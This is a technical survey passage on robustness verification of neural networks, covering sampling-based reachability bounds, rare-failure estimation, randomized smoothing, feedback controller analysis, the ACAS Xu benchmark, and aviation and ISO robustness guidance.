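The scenario approach extends the idea from a single limit to a reachable set. The designer chooses a family of shapes with m adjustable parameters, then computes the smallest one that contains all K sampled outputs. If this optimization problem is convex, the set misses at most a share ε of the outputs, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

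K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m)

*Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021) uses this rule. A box around two outputs has four parameters, two for its center and two for its widths. At 95% confidence, the box needs 1,400 samples for ε = 1% and 14,000 for ε = 0.1%, regardless of the number of inputs.

A sharper formula reduces the requirement from 1,400 samples to about 775. It also lets the designer discard the most extreme outputs to get a smaller box, but discarding ten of them raises the requirement to about 3,100 samples.

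For nonconvex shapes, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, recommend building the set from some of the samples and counting how many of the rest fall outside it. They tested this on a chaotic oscillator with 3,000 samples and a β of one in a billion. Using half the samples for each step, they bounded the missed share at 1.8% in about 15 seconds. An older method, which solves the problem again with each sample left out, took 22 minutes and gave a bound of 3.5%. On a quadrotor drone model, the best split of the samples gave a bound of 1.9% in under a minute, while the older method gave 5.1% in five and a half hours. The method needs only samples of the output, so it also works for neural networks, although neither test system was one.

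### Why the rare deviations can still be large

A low violation probability does not limit the size of the violations. The three-neuron spike covers only 0.01% of its allowed inputs, so a test of 5,000 samples could miss it.

Knowing the Lipschitz constant L helps only when there are few inputs. Suppose the disturbances are uniform in a Euclidean ball of radius 1 with d dimensions, and a share ε of them pushes the output above the limit. Dietrich and colleagues prove that the output may still exceed the limit by as much as

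L × ε^(1/d)

A cone proves this, because a cone of radius r rises to a height of Lr but fills only a share rᵈ of the ball. With ε = 0.0006, the excess can reach 0.024L in two dimensions and 0.99L in 784. Keeping the excess below a tenth of L takes on the order of 10ᵈ samples. The paper adds that anyone who knows enough about a system to remove the probability from the guarantee can often calculate an ordinary upper bound.

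Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove a similar limit for systems that evolve over time. An estimate of the reachable set can miss a thin, distant region and still satisfy its probability guarantee. For the estimate to come within a distance r of the whole set, the number of samples must grow exponentially with both the number of state variables and the length of time. With ten state variables, dynamics that can double distances, and an r of one tenth of the initial set's radius, their formula implies that every method based on independent random samples needs more than 11 billion samples on some system to reach 95% confidence. The proof does not cover methods that choose each sample based on earlier ones. In their experiments, one such method needed fewer samples, but the number still grew with dimension in the same way.

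### Estimating very rare failures

Plain sampling needs about 1/ε samples just to see one failure of probability ε. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It requires a score s that measures how close the network is to a violation, with s ≥ 0 for an actual violation. For a classifier, s can be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. The algorithm has four steps:

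1. Draw 10,000 random disturbances and calculate s for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy by a random walk that never goes below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches 0.

The estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round and the share of violations in the last. If six rounds each keep 10% of the disturbances, and 30% of those in a seventh and final round are violations, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million.

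The splitting method was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had shown that 172 of the 500 properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and, even with 10 billion samples, missed eight of the rarest violations. Splitting also works on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

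The algorithm never stops if no violation exists, so Webb and colleagues end it when the estimate falls below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Unlike the 3/N rule, this estimate does not come with a confidence level. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) declined to use the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* because it appeared to have no formal guarantee of that kind.

Splitting also depends on s rising gradually towards a violation. On the spike network, 99.99% of inputs give exactly the same output, so the top 10% are no different from the rest and the level never rises.

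### Mean squared error under Gaussian noise

Levene and Harris apply a sampled quantile to the error of a network over a whole data set. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs, calculate the mean squared error against the correct answers, and repeat this many times. The network is θ-robust if θ is the smallest number that the error stays below in at least 95% of the repetitions:

P(mean squared error ≤ θ) ≥ 0.95

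The noise is proportional to the natural spread of each input, with scaling factor σ. On MNIST, θ reaches twice the noise-free error at σ = 0.15 when every pixel has noise, and at σ = 0.46 when about a quarter of the pixels do. For a network that diagnoses heart disease, θ stays below twice the noise-free error even at σ = 1.

This measure suits an engineer who wants to know how noisy a sensor can be before a network's overall accuracy suffers, but it does not limit the deviation at any single input. The MNIST test used 1,000 images and scored a completely wrong prediction as 1. A network could be completely wrong on 27 images and still meet the limit of 0.027, which is twice the noise-free error. The error is also measured from the correct answer, so a disturbance that moves a bad prediction towards that answer lowers the error, however large the deviation.

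θ also does not limit the effect of a deliberately chosen disturbance. Each image receives its own random noise, so unusually high and low errors largely cancel over 1,000 images, and θ is close to the average error. Random sampling will almost never produce a disturbance designed for one image, and if it did, the quantile would hardly change.

### Which distribution to assume

All the guarantees so far depend on the distribution of the disturbances. For the linear output with 784 equal weights, independent pixel errors almost never reach half the maximum deviation, but a single random error shared by all the pixels reaches it half the time. A camera fault that always adds 0.1 to every pixel produces the maximum deviation every time. Even a million tests with independent noise would not reveal either problem.

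Webb and colleagues concede that an adversary doesn't draw inputs at random. Where an effective adversary exists, they say, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are, and the counterexamples may even have probability zero.

Defenders of probabilistic robustness have two replies. One is from Zhao, who treats adversaries as a security problem and random failures as a safety problem, and regards probabilistic robustness as evidence of safety. This answers the objection about adversaries but not the one about the faulty camera, because a faulty camera is a safety problem that involves no adversary.

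The other reply is to stop assuming a single distribution. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree that engineers rarely know the true distribution, and say that the usual Gaussian and uniform choices are only illustrations. They define a network's robustness at an input as the lowest probability of a correct prediction across an admissible set of distributions. This value is at most the probability under any single distribution in the set, and at least the worst-case robustness.

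If a deviation of half the maximum counts as a failure for the linear output, the probability of success is almost 1 when the admissible set contains only independent errors. Adding the shared random error to the set lowers this probability to one half, and adding the constant fault lowers it to 0. Wang and colleagues prove the general result that their measure equals worst-case robustness if the set contains every distribution, including those that always produce the same disturbance.

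The disagreement is then about which distributions to admit, and a designer needs evidence about the sensor and its faults to settle it. Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution by training a mixture of Gaussians, but this search can fail to find it, just as a search for adversarial examples can miss the worst case. Their estimates are lower than those for the common distributions, but may therefore still be too high.

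### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to prove a worst-case guarantee. It replaces the original classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, whose answer for an input x is the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs x. Cohen and colleagues proved how far an input can move before g's answer can change. If f returns the most common class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then no disturbance of Euclidean size below

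R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

changes the answer of g. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. When p_B is 1 − p_A, as with two classes, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

To see why, take two classes and move x by a disturbance Δx. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the leading class loses some of its votes. It loses the most if f has a flat boundary at right angles to Δx. Since a share p_A of the original cloud lies on the near side, that boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. After the move, the leading class has a share of

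Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖Δx‖/σ)

For the worst-case f, the top class's share of the votes stays above one half as long as ‖Δx‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f with the same p_A keeps at least as large a share, so the proof requires no assumptions about the network.

In practice, a program has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading class, then on 100,000 new copies to count that class's votes. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the class receives 90,300 votes. With 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

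Smoothing replaces the network's output at each input with its average output when Gaussian noise is added to that input. This flattens high, narrow spikes, which hardly affect a function's average and so kept averages from limiting the maximum earlier. Noise with σ = 0.1 lowers the peak of the three-neuron spike from 1 to 0.0002. If an output always lies between 0 and 1, its smoothed version has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.5, a disturbance of size 0.1 can therefore change the smoothed output by at most 0.08, however sensitive the original network is.

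The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network f. For f, the same formula gives an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy copy of the image to an error, whereas the certificate is a lower limit. Ford and colleagues' upper limit was 0.23 for a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. If those errors all belong to one other class, the smoothed classifier is certified at the original image to the same distance.

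### What smoothing costs

The noise makes images harder to classify, so the designer has to train f on noisy images, and more noise means lower accuracy. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, using for each radius the noise level that certified the most images:

| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without a disturbance | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
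| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

Certifying one image took 110 seconds, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Classifying an image without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%. An adversary can also force the program to abstain by finding a disturbance that nearly ties the vote.

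The number of samples limits the radius too. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies the same class, the reasoning behind the 3/N rule shows only that p_A is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would require about 24 million copies.

Smoothing gives much weaker guarantees for the infinity norm. A disturbance that changes each of d inputs by δ has Euclidean size δ√d, so a Euclidean radius R guarantees an infinity-norm radius of only R/√d. For a color image with 150,528 inputs, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees an infinity-norm radius of 0.0013, a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The usual ImageNet bound of 4/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table. Proving a larger radius would require more information about f, because Cohen and colleagues show that for every disturbance longer than R, some classifier with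 the same vote shares would change its smoothed answer.

Larger versions of the same picture remain recognizable under stronger noise, so σ, and with it R, can grow with resolution. If σ can grow in proportion to √d, the infinity-norm radius stays the same instead of shrinking.

In 2026, Brau and colleagues still saw the method's main strength as its ability to smooth any classifier without access to its internals. They judged that its use is strongly hindered by the computation it requires and by a guarantee that is only probabilistic. A network built with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one run per certificate, and the certificate carries no risk of sampling error.

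## Sensitivity of neural controllers and what safety standards ask for

A network that controls a vehicle partly determines its own next input, so its errors can accumulate, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. To prove such a vehicle safe, an engineer has to bound the network's output and the vehicle's motion together.

### How errors build up in a loop

Suppose a vehicle's distance from its intended path keeps 0.9 of its value at each step, and a control error e of at most 0.1 is added:

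xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + eₖ

The deviation is largest when every error is 0.1 with the same sign. Starting from 0, it reaches 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.90 after 22, and it approaches

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0

If the errors are independent and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, each has variance 0.0033. The variance of the deviation approaches 0.0033/(1 − 0.9²), or 0.0175, so the root mean square deviation is about 0.13. The maximum deviation is 7.5 times the root mean square deviation, compared with a ratio of 1.7 for a single error. If the state keeps 0.99 of its value at each step instead of 0.9, the ratio for the deviation rises to 24.

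The worst case here is a steady bias, a common sensor fault. Errors of 0.1 that alternate in sign would never move the state by more than 0.1.

An average measured on recorded data may also understate the network's sensitivity in a control loop. Once errors push the vehicle off its usual path, the network receives inputs that may be rare in the data, and its average sensitivity on those inputs may be much higher.

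So far the errors have not depended on the state, but a controller reacts to the state. If the network adds a correction of −0.2x, each deviation shrinks to 0.7 of its value per step, and the maximum deviation falls to 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. If it adds 0.2x, each deviation grows by 10% per step without limit. Both networks have a Lipschitz constant of 0.2, so the size of the sensitivity alone doesn't determine whether the loop is safe.

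### Bounding every trajectory

Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, combined bounds on the network with a model of the plant, which is the engineers' term for the machine under control. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Bound the network's outputs for all inputs that this set allows, using small boxes and layer-by-layer intervals.
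3. Use the plant model to bound the next state for every combination of a state in the set and a control within the bound.
4. Repeat from the new set until the end of the chosen period.

The program returns "safe" if none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, and "uncertain" otherwise. The test system had two states and a network with five hidden neurons, and the program proved it safe for 10 steps. To allow for sensor errors as well, an engineer can widen the network's input box by the disturbance bound before the second step.

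In 2020, Xiang and colleagues applied the same loop to a cruise control system. A network with two layers of 20 tanh neurons sets the car's acceleration every 0.2 seconds. Its inputs are the chosen speed, the chosen time gap, the car's own speed, and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. An existing tool called CORA bounds the motion of both cars between control updates.

In the test, the car ahead brakes hard. The cars start 83 to 86 meters apart, both traveling at 30.0 to 30.2 meters per second. The following car must keep a distance of 10 meters plus 1.4 seconds of travel at its current speed. Xiang and colleagues proved that it does so for 5 seconds, or 25 control steps. The proof ends while the car ahead is still moving at roughly 20 meters per second, so it does not cover the whole stop. It also assumes exact sensor readings.

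Longer proofs are difficult because the bounds tend to widen. With the plant that keeps 0.9 of its state and the network that adds −0.2x, an interval of possible states of width 1 actually shrinks to 0.7 after one time step. But the third step of the algorithm combines every state with every control, including pairs that can't occur together, so it calculates a width of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. After 25 time steps, the calculated width is 10.8, while the true width is 0.0001.

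The error comes from ignoring how the control depends on the state, the same dependency problem that loosens intervals inside a network. A more accurate bound on the network would not help, since the width of 0.2 is already exact. A method that writes the control as a linear function of the state can add 0.9x and −0.2x to get 0.7x. The growth also depends on the plant, and Xiang and Johnson's test plant limits it by settling quickly even without control.

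### Feedback results from 2026

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of the same system under different disturbances. It bounds the gain, which is the largest ratio of the difference in output to the difference in disturbance. Each difference is measured as the square root of its sum of squares over time. The loop that keeps 0.9 of its state at each step has a gain of 10.

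The simplest test, the small-gain test, multiplies the plant's gain by the network's Lipschitz constant and requires the product to be below 1. For the network that adds −0.2x, the product is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the loop fails the test even though it is stable. A more precise test combines the plant model with a slope condition for every neuron, like those in LipSDP. This test accounts for the direction of the network's response but needs a matrix that grows with the number of neurons.

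Wang and colleagues' method first condenses most of the network with fast Lipschitz algorithms, including ECLipsE. The size of the final problem depends on the plant and on the widths of the last two layers, but not on the depth. These are the lowest gain bounds that each approach obtained:

| System | Network | Every neuron | New method | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 state | 60 layers of 50 neurons | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
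| 1 state | 5,000 layers of 50 neurons | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| 5 states | 60 layers of 50 neurons | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| 5 states | 5,000 layers of 50 neurons | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking, 4 states | 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

The tests ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, where the most precise one failed at 80 layers. On networks of up to 120 layers, the new method took about as long as the small-gain tests. With the faster Lipschitz algorithms, it could also test the 5,000-layer networks within an hour. The first four rows are synthetic examples. In the docking example, the network adds a correction to a conventional controller, and the bound allows each thruster's force to be wrong by up to 5%.

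A gain bound limits the total deviation over time, so it only loosely limits the deviation at any one moment. In the loop with gain 10, errors of 0.1 for 100 steps have a combined size of 1.0. The gain bound therefore allows a deviation of 10 at a single step, ten times the true maximum.

*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates a bound for each moment. The program plans a path and a feedback controller together, and surrounds the path with a "tube" that contains every state the disturbances can cause. It approximates the motion near the path with linear equations, bounds the approximation error, and treats that error as a further disturbance. Because the controller pushes deviations back towards the path, the tube need not keep widening. For a simulated drone, the tube stayed narrow for 7,500 steps, while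 the bounds from an interval-based tool diverged after a few steps.

The program repeats its calculation to improve the plan. Fang and colleagues measured the time for each repetition on a graphics processor:

| System | States | Time per repetition | Control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 7 | 15 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Drone moving in a plane | 6 | 20 ms | 150 ms |
| Eight linked drones | 96 | 88 ms | 100 ms |
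| Pushing a T-shaped object | 5 | 762 ms | 1,000 ms |

They also computed tubes for 14 linked drones, with 168 states in total. All the repetitions fit within one control step, but a plan may need many repetitions to converge.

Only the pushing task involves a neural network, which serves as the model of the plant, not the controller. When Fang and colleagues left out the approximation error, the tube was half as wide, but some simulated runs went outside it. All the runs stayed inside when the error was included. The guarantee applies to the network's predictions of how the object moves, but not to the difference between those predictions and the object's actual motion.

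### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for verifying neural controllers is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers trained the networks to reproduce a large lookup table in much less memory. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network to use.

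Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks in 2017. The verification competition applies four of these properties to all 45 networks and each of the other six to one network, for a total of 186 standard questions. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved that the property holds in 139 of them and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The properties cover large regions of possible encounters rather than small disturbances around one input. One of them requires that, if the previous advice was to turn weakly left and the vertical separation is large, the next advice be "clear of conflict" or weak left again. Katz and colleagues found an input for which a network breaks this rule, but such a counterexample doesn't show that the aircraft would collide.

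The proofs are similarly limited because each one covers a single decision. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a sequence of decisions, since each piece of advice changes their positions and helps determine which network is used next. Proving that the aircraft never collide would require a model of their motion, as in the cruise control example.

The published ACAS Xu standard uses lookup tables, not the 45 networks, so the proofs and counterexamples for those networks do not apply directly to equipment built to that standard. Research on certifying a neural version continues. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) defines the operating conditions for PYCASX, another collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression.

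### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for machine learning. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal therefore covers networks that learn to imitate a lookup table, which is supervised learning, but not yet the many other neural controllers that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

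EASA gives more detailed guidance in a series of concept papers. In Issue 02, from March 2024, it asks for both statistical performance and stability over a stated region. For statistical performance, an applicant should provide numerical generalization bounds, which limit how much worse the network may do on new data than in training, and check them on test data. These bounds describe average performance over a distribution of inputs.

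Stability concerns the effect of small input changes, and the applicant has to verify it over the whole operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. This requirement is close to a limit on maximum sensitivity at every input in that domain. A separate objective covers robustness in adverse conditions.

These objectives do not require a formal certificate. In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing as part of the expected evidence and says the amount of evidence should match the safety risk.

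The September paper suggests that authorities ask where the boundaries of the operational domain lie, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence relates to the safety assessment. It prescribes neither a norm nor a value for the disturbance bound δ. To answer the authorities' questions, an applicant would have to justify δ from the operating conditions and the consequences of an error rather than copy a value from an image-classification benchmark.

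EASA also set up the MLEAP research project to recommend methods and tools for meeting its requirements, according to the project's report. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) opened it for comment in June, and the consultation closed in August.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement.

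Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess several properties, including stability, sensitivity and reachability. Stability means that a network's decision stays the same throughout a region, as in a classifier's certificate. Sensitivity, like the maximum sensitivity discussed here, concerns how far the output can vary within the region. Reachability matters for a network that acts repeatedly on its surroundings.

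The user must define the region and the disturbances, because the accuracy of the radar or camera differs from system to system. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same method and obtain certificates of very different value. A certificate for a δ of 0.001 offers little protection if the sensor is often wrong by 0.01.

### Whether disturbance bounds are realistic

Many engineers object that a norm-bounded disturbance describes real sensor errors poorly. A single δ gives an error of 1 meter the same weight as an error of 1 radian unless the inputs are rescaled. It also allows every combination of errors within the bound, including many that no sensor would produce, but excludes larger errors, such as those a frozen reading can cause.

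The easiest improvement is a separate bound for each sensor. The output of a single linear neuron can then change by at most

|w₁|δ₁ + … + |wₙ|δₙ

For y = 3x₁ − 4x₂, suppose the first sensor may be off by 0.1 and the second by only 0.01. The maximum deviation in y is 0.34, compared with 0.7 when both bounds are 0.1. Interval methods and most verification tools accept boxes with sides of different lengths, so unequal bounds require no extra computation. The cruise control test also used different ranges for its initial states, with 2 meters for one car's position and 0.2 meters per second for its speed.

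Separate bounds still treat the errors as unrelated, but an engineer can instead model their physical cause. For example, suppose a linear output has 784 pixel inputs, half with weight 0.01 and half with weight −0.01. If each pixel can be off by up to 0.1 independently, the maximum deviation is 0.784. If the error instead consists of a lighting change that shifts all pixels equally by up to 0.09, plus noise of up to 0.01 in each pixel, the shift cancels because the weights sum to zero, and the maximum deviation is 0.078, a tenth as large.

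The 2026 feedback methods accept such models. Wang and colleagues describe a thruster's error as a percentage of its force, and their framework can also include delays and actuator limits. Fang and colleagues let the size of the disturbance depend on the state, which would suit a sensor that becomes less accurate with distance.

A physical model that leaves something out can make a proof less reliable. The lighting calculation assumes that all pixels shift equally, so it does not cover a shadow over half the image. If the shadow darkened only the pixels with positive weights by 0.09, the output would change by 0.35. The box of independent errors covers this shadow, even though it looks unrealistic.

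Sensor noise often has no strict limit, so errors may sometimes exceed even a well-chosen δ. Suppose a sensor takes ten readings a second, its errors are normally distributed, and δ is three standard deviations. The error exceeds δ in 0.27% of readings, or about 97 times an hour. The certificate does not apply to those readings, although the system may still be safe.

An engineer can combine the two kinds of evidence by choosing δ based on the acceptable risk. If a certificate covers every error up to δ, the probability of a violation is at most the probability that some error exceeds δ. In aviation, catastrophic failures are commonly limited to about one per billion flight hours. For this sensor, δ would have to be about 7.6 standard deviations to make larger errors that rare.

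No practical test can confirm that errors follow a normal distribution so far from the mean, and a fault such as a loose cable would not follow one. A monitor that rejects implausible readings can enforce part of the bound, but it may miss a slow drift because the reading can look plausible at every step. In the loop that keeps 0.9 of its state each step, a drift that settles at 0.1 eventually moves the vehicle by 1.0, the full worst-case deviation.
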